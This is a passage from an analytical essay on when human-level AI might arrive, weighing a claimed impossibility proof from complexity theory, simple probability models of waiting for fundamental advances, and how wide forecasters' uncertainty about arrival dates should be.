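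Whether this clarification is fair or a patch of the kind Lakatos condemned, it weakens the claim that human-level AI is far off. If reasoning models count as a fundamental advance, one arrived within about three years of Marcus's essay, and sceptics can't treat the need for an advance as a reason to expect decades. If reasoning models are just more deep learning, then deep learning has done much of what sceptics said it could not do. A defender may reply that the field needs several more advances. That is possible, but the defender should then say which ones, and what AI will be unable to do until they arrive.

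ARC Prize comes closest to putting these arguments to the test. It publishes each new test while leading models still fail it, so each one comes with a new prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

Optimists, too, can change what counts as deep learning. Lovely's view that new methods take over from old ones explains why AI has passed every announced wall. But if every new method counts as a continuation of deep learning, no breakthrough could show that deep learning was not enough. Anyone who says that present methods will suffice should say now which additions would prove them wrong. A system that changes its own weights as it works would be a good case to settle in advance, since some people would call it a fundamental advance and others ordinary engineering.

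## Is there a proof that machine learning cannot reach human-level AI?

A mathematical proof that machine learning cannot reach human level would support the claim that human-level AI is far off better than any forecast could, and it would hold no matter how many predictions about deep learning had failed. The best-known attempt is by van Rooij, Guest and other cognitive scientists and computer scientists. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), they write that they "formally prove" that creating human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, and they call such systems "decoys".

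### Tractable and NP-hard problems

Suppose a host is choosing dinner guests from a list of 100 people, subject to rules such as "Ann comes, or Ben stays away, or Carl comes". Each rule has three parts, at least one of which must hold. Checking a proposed guest list against the rules is quick, but finding one that satisfies them all may take much longer, because there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible lists. Computer scientists call this problem 3-SAT.

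A problem is tractable if some method solves every case in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. For n = 100, a computer that does a billion steps a second needs a hundred-thousandth of a second for n² steps, but about 40 trillion years for 2ⁿ.

P is the class of tractable yes-or-no problems. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, as with the guest list. A problem is NP-hard if a tractable method for it would give tractable methods for everything in NP. 3-SAT is NP-hard. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem is tractable, which would mean that P does not equal NP, but nobody has proved it.

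Researchers show that a new problem is hard with a reduction, a recipe for solving an old problem using any method that solves the new one. If the old problem is NP-hard and the recipe is quick, the new problem is NP-hard too.

### The theorem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by learning from data. Ingenia can draw as many examples as needed from a distribution D, which pairs situations with the ways people behave in them. The examples contain no errors, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues also grant that human thought is a form of computation, so a suitable program exists.

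Ingenia's task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than a given limit K, such that for a situation s drawn at random

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ is the set of human-like ones in situation s, and n is the maximum length of a situation's description in bits. If 4 of 16 possible behaviours are human-like, a random choice is right 25% of the time, and Ingenia's program only has to beat that by a small margin, ε(n). The margin may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Ingenia needs only a similarly small chance of finding such a program.

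The proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a set of random examples, each a string of n bits with a label of 0 or 1. Either some program of at most k bits is guaranteed to predict the label perfectly, or no program that short does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to decide which is true. Hirahara proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022) that this is NP-hard, even though the two cases are nearly as different as they could be.

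The reduction then runs as follows.

1. Suppose that a tractable method for AI-by-Learning exists.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and set K equal to k.
3. Run the learning method many times, and test each program it produces on fresh examples.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect short program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.
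5. This procedure is quick and almost always right, so Perfect-vs-Chance would be tractable. Since it is NP-hard, the supposed learning method cannot exist.

Because the procedure uses random choices, the last step needs a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. The exact result, in the paper's appendix, is that a polynomial-time method for AI-by-Learning would imply NP ⊆ BPP. BPP is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly using random choices, with a small chance of error. Most experts believe that NP is not contained in BPP, but this too is unproved.

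### Two distributions with one name

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy points out that the second step has a gap because the meaning of D changes. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem, D describes human behaviour. In the proof, D can be any distribution from which a computer can quickly draw examples. A method that learns human behaviour might fail completely on the artificial strings of Perfect-vs-Chance. It would then not help solve that problem, and there would be no contradiction.

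If D can be any such distribution, the proof is valid, but it shows only that no tractable method can learn everything. Computer scientists have known roughly this since the 1980s. Later hardness results have the same form. For example, *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) proves, under a similar assumption, that there is some class of functions that no method can learn both quickly and from few examples. To apply such a result to human-level AI, someone would have to show that human behaviour belongs to such a class.

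Guerzhoy also shows that the argument would rule out things machine learning already does. Nothing in the mathematics refers to people, so one could replace "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a standard image collection, and conclude that no computer can learn to label them. Neural networks have done this well since 2012. The argument would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

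Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. Chess players nearly always make legal moves, and people writing English rarely produce random strings of letters. Learning methods can exploit this structure through an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to prefer some patterns over others. Convolutional networks, for instance, look for the same small patterns all over an image, which suits photographs. The right bias can make a particular distribution easy to learn, though no bias helps with every distribution. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved that a good bias for human behaviour doesn't exist, not that one does.

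According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has stressed that the distribution D is not completely arbitrary, because a computer must be able to draw examples from it quickly. This is a weak restriction, since a computer can also quickly produce gibberish that no person would write. The original paper also argues that Ingenia's perfect data and free choice of method make the theorem's problem easier than the real one, so the real one must be at least as hard. But Ingenia's problem is also harder in one way, because Ingenia must cope with any distribution, and nobody has shown that the advantages outweigh this.

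Van Rooij and colleagues also explain why AI seems to succeed despite the theorem. They allow that learning may work in "trivially simple situations", and they argue that when an AI system looks very human-like, people have not tested it critically enough. The second answer can explain away any success, which makes it unfalsifiable in Popper's sense. The first is hard to reconcile with language models. Writing the next token of a text is a human behaviour, and a random choice among 100,000 tokens would match the writer's about once in 100,000 tries. Models match it far more often, even after a thousand words of text, which is a situation of roughly 50,000 bits. The theorem sets such a low bar for success that, if it applied to human behaviour, models should not be able to do this at scale.

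### A limit on the program's length

Another weakness in the proof is the limit K. In Hirahara's hard cases, the label follows a simple rule based on whether the sum of certain bits of the string is odd. Hirahara notes that a rule that fits the examples is easy to find with Gaussian elimination, a standard way of solving simultaneous equations. The hard part is deciding whether a much shorter program would also fit them.

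Writing out a rule of this kind takes about n bits, one to mark whether each bit of the string counts. These cases can therefore be hard only when the program is limited to fewer than roughly n bits, which is less than it takes to describe a single situation. An engineer with a little more memory could write down the rule and predict every label. AI developers have that much memory, because the weights of a large language model take up far more space than any prompt.

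Some learning problems stay hard however long the program is allowed to be. If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, nobody can learn to predict the output of a good encryption scheme without the key. Guerzhoy considers whether this could rescue the theorem, since a person can encrypt messages with pen and paper. However, failing to predict messages encrypted with a secret key doesn't show that an AI system falls short of human level, because people can't predict them either. If the data included the key and the intermediate steps, the task might become easy. A repaired proof would have to show that some ordinary human ability is comparably hard to learn.

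### Hard in the worst case, easy in many others

If P and NP differ, no tractable method solves every case of an NP-hard problem, but many cases may still be easy. For example, if each of the host's rules can be met by inviting somebody, the host can meet them all by inviting all 100 people.

Rules with only two parts are also easy. Suppose the rules include "Ann comes, or Ben comes" and "Ben stays away, or Carl comes". If Ann stays away, Ben has to come, and then Carl does too. The host follows this chain until it ends or contradicts itself. If it ends, those choices are safe and the host moves on to the people who remain. If it contradicts itself, Ann must come, and the host follows the chain from there. The host never has to try all 2¹⁰⁰ lists. Guerzhoy uses this two-part problem, called 2-SAT, to argue that the hardness of 3-SAT in general does not show that a particular set of rules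 is hard.

*The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a 1992 theorem by Blum and Rivest about a neural network with two hidden units and one output unit, each of which can only switch on or off. Deciding whether any choice of weights makes this network classify a given set of examples correctly is NP-complete, and therefore NP-hard. Developers nonetheless train networks with billions of weights. They use smoother units, accept some errors and never face the worst possible set of examples.

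Complexity theory has some practical relevance to the limits of AI, though the forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* claims it has none. Encryption protects bank accounts because breaking it seems to be hard for nearly every key. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, says that AI and other advances already provide most of the benefits people expected if P equalled NP, while codes remain unbreakable. A proof that machine learning cannot reach human-level AI would need to show that learning human abilities is hard in the cases that arise in practice, as code-breaking seems to be.

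### What the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

Intractable problems can differ greatly in how fast they get harder as they grow. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes exponentially many steps, as in 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted it with a computer-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published a separate refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

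The refutation does not undermine the theorem of van Rooij and colleagues. Hirahara's proof of NP-hardness does not use the hypothesis, which he mentions only when describing other researchers' work. The theorem assumes that NP is not contained in BPP. The refutation does not settle whether that is true, or whether P equals NP, because a method for 3-SAT can be much faster than exponential and still take more steps than any fixed power of n.

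But van Rooij and colleagues go beyond the theorem when they write that scaling up even to situations of medium size must consume an "astronomical" amount of resources. That depends on how fast the required resources grow, which their assumption does not settle. For example, 2^√n also outgrows every fixed power of n, yet for n = 100 it comes to only 1,024 steps, compared with about 10³⁰ for 2ⁿ. Until the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted in October, someone could have used it to argue for faster growth, though they would still have had to work out what it implied for AI-by-Learning. The refutation does not provide a fast way to learn human behaviour either, because translating a learning problem into 3-SAT can make it much larger.

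### Other arguments for impossibility

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue instead from physics and biology that human-level AI is mathematically impossible, because people are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture. They add that intelligence has to work in "non-ergodic" environments, where long observation of the past does not reveal what will happen in future. This is a good reason to expect any model of a person or an economy to make mistakes. But it would rule out human-level AI only if human-level work required a model free of such mistakes, and people manage without one. Doctors, for example, treat patients without being able to predict everything their bodies will do.

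*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts such arguments by their claims about human-level language. Some skeptics argue that no computer could produce it, or not in a reasonable time. Others argue that a language model could not represent the necessary program, or could not learn it from a feasible amount of data, and a few deny that human language is a computation at all. Many arguments that seem to belong to another category are about learning. LeCun's case for world models is an example, since a large enough network could in principle contain a world model, but it may not be able to learn one from text alone. Guerzhoy finds that even the arguments precise enough to state mathematically are far from being proved.

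Guerzhoy also offers an argument in the other direction. Evolution is a physical process that produced people, so if producing human-level language is intractable, then either P equals NP after all or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. But evolution did not learn from examples of human behaviour, so its success does not show that such learning is tractable. Intractability is also about how the required computation grows as problems get larger without limit, while evolution had to produce minds of only one size.

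### Whether the theorem concerns dates

The point about size also applies to timelines. Even if the theorem applied to human behaviour, it would not establish how many steps learning takes at the size that human-level AI requires. Predicting a date would require knowing that number, the size itself, and how fast computing power will grow. Van Rooij and colleagues give none of these, so the "next few decades" in their conclusion does not come from the proof.

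The theorem also fits badly with the claim that human-level AI is far off because it needs a fundamental advance. Ingenia may already use any future method, so no advance in learning would help. The natural conclusion would be that learning from human behaviour never produces human-level AI, though other routes would remain open. The theorem also concerns whether a program behaves as people do, whereas human-level AI has to do the work that people can do. A system that proves theorems in 17 million lines of Lean does mathematicians' work without behaving like any mathematician.

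Van Rooij and colleagues aim much of their argument at companies that call human-level AI inevitable. They reason that nobody can call it inevitable without a tractable method that provably finds it. Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved it inevitable. But the same is true of most things that people reasonably expect, and human-level AI could be likely within ten years even if nobody can prove that it will arrive.

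## If new ideas are needed, how long should they take?

If the sceptics are right that deep learning cannot reach human level without a fundamental advance, the time to human-level AI depends on how often such advances arrive. Many people conclude that it is decades away without considering this. If fundamental advances arrive every fifty years or so, human-level AI is probably far off, but if they arrive every three or four years, it may not be.

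### The arithmetic of waiting

A simple model treats advances as arriving at random, at a steady average rate of λ a year. A rate of 0.3 means one advance every three and a third years on average. Suppose human-level AI needs k advances, and researchers can't start on the second before they have the first. The mean wait is then k/λ years, and the chance of having all k within t years is

P = 1 − e^(−λt) · [1 + λt + (λt)²/2! + … + (λt)^(k−1)/(k−1)!].

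For three advances at 0.3 a year, the mean wait is 10 years, and the chance of finishing within five is about 19%.

If different teams can work on all k problems at once, and each problem gives way at rate λ, the chance is

P = (1 − e^(−λt))^k,

and the mean wait is (1/λ)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k). Three advances at 0.3 a year now take about six years on average, with a 47% chance of finishing within five. The table gives the chance of finishing within five years for other rates and numbers.

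| Advances needed | 0.1 a year | 0.3 a year | 0.6 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 78% | 95% |
| 3, one after another | 1.4% | 19% | 58% |
| 3, in parallel | 6% | 47% | 86% |
| 6, one after another | 0.001% | 0.4% | 8% |
| 6, in parallel | 0.4% | 22% | 74% |

The claim that deep learning needs new ideas is compatible with almost any date for human-level AI. Even someone who thinks all six problems on Bouchard's list need separate advances could conclude that the chance of reaching it soon is anywhere from almost zero to good.

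The model leaves out the time it takes to turn an idea into a working system, which matters over short periods. If developers need two years after the last advance, the 19% falls to 6% and the 47% to 21%.

We can also use the formula to work out the rate from the probability. If three advances in sequence have only a 0.1% chance of arriving within five years, the rate must be about 0.038 a year, or one advance every 26 years. Whether that is reasonable depends on how often such advances have arrived before.

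### Past advances

In 2026 Scott Alexander listed the landmarks that led to today's language models in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. The table is based on his list, with a short description of each landmark.

| Date | Advance | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | Neural networks | Machines that learn by adjusting the strength of connections |
| 1967 | Multi-layer perceptron | Trainable layers between input and output |
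| 2010 | Modern deep learning | Many layers, large datasets and fast chips |
| 2017 | Transformer | A design that lets each token draw directly on earlier ones, so that chips can process a long text all at once in training |
| 2022 | Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Training on people's ratings of answers, which turned text predictors into chatbots |
| 2024 | Reasoning models | Step-by-step work on a scratchpad before answering, strengthened by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers |

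Other people would date modern deep learning to AlexNet in 2012, and would dispute which entries are fundamental. Even the transformer might not qualify. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, points out that many researchers had seen the value of attention, the transformer's central mechanism, before 2017. The Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas told him that somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier. On this account, the transformer was a clever combination of existing ideas.

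A good deal of progress also came from work that wasn't fundamental. Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, describes a study that compared public training datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026. In that study, better data explained more of the improvement in pretraining than better designs did, and the data improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate artificial examples.

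Marcus, on the other side of the debate, has also complained that the terms are vague. When Alexander offered him a bet on whether a "deep learning based model" would succeed, Marcus objected in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* that the phrase could include a hybrid in which deep learning is only one part. This vagueness also makes advances hard to count, because someone who counts hybrids as deep learning will find fewer advances.

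If we take Alexander's list at face value, three advances followed modern deep learning in 16 years, a rate of about 0.19 a year. At that rate, three more would have a 7% chance of arriving within five years if they had to come in sequence, and a 23% chance if they could be pursued in parallel. But three events are too few to estimate a rate precisely. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.55 a year, which puts the chance of three sequential advances within five years anywhere from 0.1% to 52%. The historical record is therefore too sparse to distinguish Bouchard's estimate from a 50% chance.

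The interval is also too narrow. Alexander picked the ideas already knowing that they had led to language models, and the next advances may be of a different kind.

A sceptic could reasonably defend a distant date by arguing that human-level AI needs several advances as big as the transformer, each building on the last. If only the transformer counts as an advance of that size, the rate since 2010 is one in 16 years, and three in sequence would have a 0.4% chance of arriving within five years. This argument is much more specific than "deep learning is not enough", and it holds only if nobody can work on the advances at the same time. If human-level AI needs just one, the same rate gives it a 27% chance of arriving within five years.

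### "New Paradigms Won't Save You"

Alexander asks how far back in the list of advances the next one would have to branch off, rather than counting advances. He notes that LeCun and Marcus usually say the field went wrong at language models and transformers, and that LeCun at least expects the replacement to be another form of deep learning. The question is then how long it would take to find an advance as big as the transformer or, at worst, as big as deep learning itself.

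His answer uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a years will probably last about a years more. One standard form gives the chance that it ends within the next t years as

t / (a + t).

In 2026 the transformer was nine years old and deep learning, by Alexander's dating, was sixteen. The median wait for an advance as big as the transformer is therefore nine years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. For one as big as deep learning, the median is sixteen years, with a 25% chance that it comes within about five. Alexander remarks that people who expect language models to suffice think human-level AI will take about the same three to five years.

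The same formula puts the chance of waiting more than 25 years at 26% for an advance like the transformer and 39% for one like deep learning. Alexander calls Lindy's Law "a useful upper bound" because he expects progress to be faster. A wait of several decades is consistent with his formula, but the formula doesn't justify confidence in one.

The estimate also depends on the starting point. Reasoning models were two years old, so counting from their arrival, the median wait for another advance of that size would be two years.

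Alexander considers two objections. The first is that researchers find the easy ideas first, so each advance takes longer than the last. He replies that fields also gain researchers, and that the two effects usually roughly cancel, so the time between advances stays about constant. The second is that a new idea takes years to produce results, as when five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. He replies that most of those years were spent scaling up, and that the data centres now exist.

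He also argues that companies won't risk much on alternatives while scaling language models still works. If it stops working, he says, they will spend "a few months of confusion" trying existing proposals, and progress will resume from where it left off. This fits awkwardly with his first argument, because if companies neglect alternatives now, the rate of new paradigms may currently be lower than the past average. Chollet complains, in a remark reprinted by Afifi-Sabet, that OpenAI's success with language models set the field back by five to ten years, which has the same implication.

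The estimate of a few months is also a guess. Alexander's list has a 43-year gap between the multi-layer perceptron and modern deep learning. Researchers in those decades had a tiny fraction of today's money and computing power, so the next gap should be much shorter, but a field can go a long time without the idea it needs.

### Byrnes on imitation and continual learning

In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives one of the more careful arguments that language models lack something fundamental. He considers a network that learns the video game Breakout by trial and error, changing its weights over a million rounds. Suppose developers train a second network to imitate this learner from its first random moves to skilled play, and then freeze the second network's weights. To imitate the learner faithfully, the frozen network would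 have to reproduce the effect of all those weight changes without changing its own weights. Byrnes thinks this is impossible in practice, and that a language model trained on human writing can't reproduce human learning for the same reason.

Byrnes often illustrates the point with a thought experiment. He imagines removing linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, from a model's training data, along with everything that depends on it, and then putting linear algebra textbooks in the prompt. He predicts that the model could not solve problems that go beyond the books. To produce each token, a model passes the text once through a fixed stack of layers. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires knowing what a matrix is, and Byrnes thinks the model would run out of layers before it got through this chain of concepts. A student would need weeks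 with the same books, but her brain would change as she read, whereas the model would have to start afresh at every token.

One commenter below the post argued that the model could take notes. It could work out what a matrix is, write an explanation that its own early layers can quickly absorb, and then build on that. Reinforcement learning could reward the notes that help. Byrnes answered that the notes only make the textbook longer, and that the model still has to understand the whole thing in a single pass. The commenter conceded that current models would fail the test but maintained that later ones might pass it, even if inefficiently.

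Nobody has run the experiment. It would be expensive at full size, though researchers could start by removing a smaller subject. The closest evidence is probably Astra's success, with fixed weights, at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. That counts somewhat against Byrnes's view, but a small game involves far fewer concepts that build on each other than linear algebra does.

If Byrnes is right, notes and long prompts will never provide continual learning, and developers will need systems that keep changing their weights. Such systems would go beyond current practice but could still be neural networks. Another commenter pointed to existing work in this direction, a method published in February 2026 by the company Sakana AI, in which one network reads a document and immediately generates a small update to another network's weights. Byrnes did not consider this real continual learning.

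An older worry is that a network overwrites what it knew about earlier tasks when it learns a new one. Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes findings that much of the earlier knowledge survives inside the network, and that retraining only the output layers recovers it fairly easily. Overwriting may therefore not be a fundamental obstacle. The essay also describes loss of plasticity, in which early learning makes a network worse at learning later.

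Byrnes and Alexander disagree less than they seem to, because Byrnes is arguing about whether an advance is necessary and Alexander about when it would come. They do disagree about where a new paradigm would start. Alexander expects it to continue from wherever language models stop. Byrnes suspects, but does not argue in the post, that no modification of a language model can produce real continual learning. If so, developers might have to start with a different kind of system and spend years bringing it up to the level of language models.

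A commenter on Astral Codex Ten had relied on Byrnes's argument and the idea that nobody can predict how long the problem will take to solve. After reading Alexander, the commenter felt there was no escape left.

### Expecting new ideas, and expecting them soon

Several prominent researchers think human-level AI needs new ideas but don't expect it to take decades. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in interviews in 2025 that it might need one or two more breakthroughs and was probably five to ten years away. Two breakthroughs in five to ten years would be a rate of 0.2 to 0.4 a year. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said AI had entered a new era of research, in which scaling alone would no longer be enough. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2025, he estimated that a system that learns as well as a person was five to twenty years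 away.

Both men run organisations that benefit if investors expect results, so their dates deserve somewhat less weight. The same applies to claims from Anthropic. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems". It also reports that Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026, which looks unlikely with less than a month of the year left.

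Patel has changed his dates a great deal while keeping his view of what is missing. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he argued that the lack of continual learning was a huge problem. He compared using a language model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and handing the next student written notes. No one would learn to play that way. He couldn't see how to build continual learning into existing models, and he doubted it would happen within the next few years.

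Patel nonetheless gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. He wrote that seven years is a long time in AI, since GPT-1 had only just come out seven years earlier. So at his most sceptical, he thought AI lacked a fundamental ability and had no idea how anyone would supply it, but still expected it in less than a decade.

In reply, an *AI 2027* co-author agreed with much of the essay but predicted the same ability for the end of 2028. The co-author argued that once AI can do most programming, research will speed up, and innovations that seem due in 2032 will arrive years earlier.

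By 13 November 2026 Patel held a similar view. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence, meaning AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, was most of a decade away. He now expected it by 2030, and thought AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years or even months. Progress in mathematics had persuaded him most. In 2024 models could barely solve high-school competition problems, but two years later they were settling questions that mathematicians had worked on for decades. Patel grants that this work hasn't involved posing deep new questions or founding new fields. But he thinks models are even better suited to AI research than to mathematics, because a company can measure whether a change makes training more efficient and doesn't much care why it works.

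Patel changed his mind about how fast AI would help find the missing pieces, but he still thought continual learning was necessary. In a follow-up eleven days later, he repeated that models lack basic learning abilities and said that GPT-6 still couldn't do the job of his video editor.

This is one commentator's judgement, and it changed a lot in three months. Others shortened their timelines around the same time, many in response to a single report on Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought people were right to shorten their timelines but worried that some were overreacting.

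### More research, harder ideas

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data, computing power, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica (2026), *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop the pace from rising further. "RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

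The estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the analysis, and that it drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of it.

Other figures are consistent with this, but they measure how much people use AI, not how much they gain from it. According to Patel, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% six months earlier. At OpenAI, the top 10% of users among researchers increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 to over $7,000 a day in one summer.

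If AI doubled the rate of fundamental advances as well, from 0.3 a year to 0.6, the chance of three in sequence within five years would rise from 19% to 58%. If AI sped them up by a factor of 1.4, the chance would be 35%. But METR measured progress on well-defined tasks, and speeding those up may not produce the missing ideas. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects AI to surpass people at the engineering side of AI research within a few years. He argues that experiments will become much easier to run, but that this won't make the models "dramatically different in nature".

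Patel and Lambert disagree about where fundamental advances come from. If the transformer was a combination of known ideas that somebody could have found two years sooner by trying more combinations, cheap experiments should bring the next advance sooner, but if that advance needs a concept nobody has yet, they may not help much. Byrnes's argument suggests today's models would be poor at forming such concepts. One of his critics replied that AI research still has plenty of easy gains that need no new concepts, so AI with this limitation might be able to automate the research anyway.

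Ideas may also get harder to find. In his 2025 essay, Patel pointed out that the computing power used to train leading models had been growing more than fourfold a year, which could not continue past 2030. Progress would then have to come mostly from better algorithms, but researchers would have used up the easy ideas there too. The yearly chance of reaching human-level AI would therefore drop sharply. He expected human-level AI either this decade or, quite possibly, much later.

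If each advance takes twice as much research as the one before, the rates for three in a row are 0.3, 0.15 and 0.075 a year. The mean wait for all three then rises from 10 years to 23, and the chance of finishing within five years falls from 19% to 4%. If AI also doubles the pace of research throughout, the mean wait is about 12 years and the chance is 17%, close to the original figures. A 12-year wait would put human-level AI at around 2038, close to Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation. A sceptic who uses the 4% figure to argue that human-level AI is almost certainly far off would have to show that ideas are getting harder to find faster than AI is speeding up the search for them.

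## Does not knowing when mean that it could be soon?

Nobody knows these rates well, and many sceptics would add that nobody can say how hard human-level AI is to build. Their critics agree, but argue that someone who can't say how hard a problem is can't say how long it will take, and so has no grounds for ruling out human-level AI in the next ten years.

The argument works against anyone who claims certainty. But "can't rule it out" applies to both a 30% chance and a one-in-a-million chance. A government would prepare for the first and ignore the second, so it needs to know what probability, if any, follows from not knowing when.

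### An argument about humility

The LessWrong contributor who estimated in 2022 that human-level AI was hundreds of years away had also written that nobody could know how long it would take to fix GPT-3's defects. A critic asked why the contributor was then so confident that it would take decades, and recommended more humility. The contributor replied that humility means having a wide probability distribution, regardless of where it is centred.

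The critic disagreed, arguing that a faraway median is overconfident because it means being "close to certainty that it isn't happening soon". The contributor replied that a close median equally means high confidence that it isn't coming later, so any point about humility "cuts both ways".

Another reader asked why this median was overconfident. The critic stopped appealing to humility and listed evidence: experts who thought human-level AI might come soon, the abilities of the latest models, Cotra's report on biological anchors, scaling laws, and a shortage of good arguments on the other side. The reader then understood the complaint to be that the contributor had ignored evidence.

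The question they left open, whether a far median implies near-certainty about the next few years, is one that arithmetic can answer.

### A far median and a near chance

Forecasters often describe an uncertain wait with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. It suits someone who might be wrong by a factor of two or ten instead of by a fixed number of years. It has two settings, the median wait m and the spread σ, which is the standard deviation of the logarithm. The chance that the wait W is no longer than t years is

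P(W ≤ t) = Φ(ln(t/m) / σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The table gives the results for a median of 50 years.

| Spread (σ) | Middle 80% of waits | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26 to 95 years | 0.06% |
| 1.0 | 14 to 180 years | 5% |
| 1.5 | 7 to 340 years | 14% |

All three forecasters would say that human-level AI is fifty years away, but one of them gives it a one-in-seven chance of arriving within ten. So a distant median rules out the next ten years only if there is evidence that the spread around it is narrow.

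A narrow spread also commits the forecaster to thinking that human-level AI is unlikely to arrive very late. Someone who sets σ at 0.5 is 90% sure that it will arrive within 95 years, which few people who say "decades or more" seem to believe. With σ at 1.5, the ten-year chance falls to 0.1% only if the median is about a thousand years. The forecaster could avoid this choice with a lopsided curve that has almost nothing in the first twenty years and a long tail afterwards, but would have to explain why arrival in those twenty years is so unlikely.

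Both sides of the LessWrong exchange were partly right. With a median of 300 years and σ at 1.5, the chance within ten years is about 1%, so a median in the hundreds nearly rules out the near future. The contributor's reply also holds, because a median of ten years with the same σ leaves a 14% chance of waiting more than fifty years, which mirrors the last row of the table.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that everyone's forecast should have a wide spread, because well-informed people disagree so much and most of them hold wide forecasts themselves. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting AI early, leaves a 10% chance that AI will take more than about 25 years to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. We can calculate a forecast's implied σ from its median and the date by which it gives a 10% chance. The table shows this σ for Ord,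 for Kokotajlo, for Cotra's 2020 report as *Biological Anchors* summarises it, and for an expert survey begun in 2012, whose results appear in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025).

| Forecast | 10% chance by | Median | Implied σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert survey, 2012 | 2022 | 2040 | 0.8 |
| Cotra, 2020 | 2031 | 2052 | 0.8 |
| Kokotajlo, 2026 | 2027 | 2030 | 1.1 |
| Ord, 2026 | 2029 | 2038 | 1.1 |

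Someone whose median forecast is 50 years, with a similar spread, would give human-level AI a 2% to 7% chance of arriving within ten years. The four forecasts have different targets, and nobody has shown that their spreads are right. But a σ of 0.5 would be narrower than any of those spreads.

### What would justify a narrow spread

A long wait is predictable if it consists of many steps whose pace is known. A walker who averages 20 miles a day can be fairly sure that 1,000 miles will take about 50 days, because good and bad days balance out. This averaging doesn't happen when the wait is for a single unpredictable event.

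The model of waiting for fundamental advances gives the same result. Suppose advances come one after another at a known average rate, set so that the median wait for human-level AI is 50 years however many advances it needs. If it needs one advance, the chance of getting it within ten years is 13%. If it needs three, the chance is 1.7%, and if it needs ten, about 0.004%.

A sceptic can therefore be confident that human-level AI is far off only if many ideas are still missing and they come one after another at a known rate. The historical record leaves that rate uncertain by a factor of more than ten, which again widens the range of possible arrival dates.

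*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) reaches a similar result with a model in which AI speeds up its own development. In its main example, a steady version of the process would take 16.65 months. Arrival stays close to that time if progress consists of many small ideas. If progress consists of a few large ones, arrival may come much later, but it also has a 14% to 20% chance of coming within a year. These numbers illustrate the mathematics and are not forecasts, and the chance of arrival within a year depends on how the model is calibrated.

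### No neutral starting point

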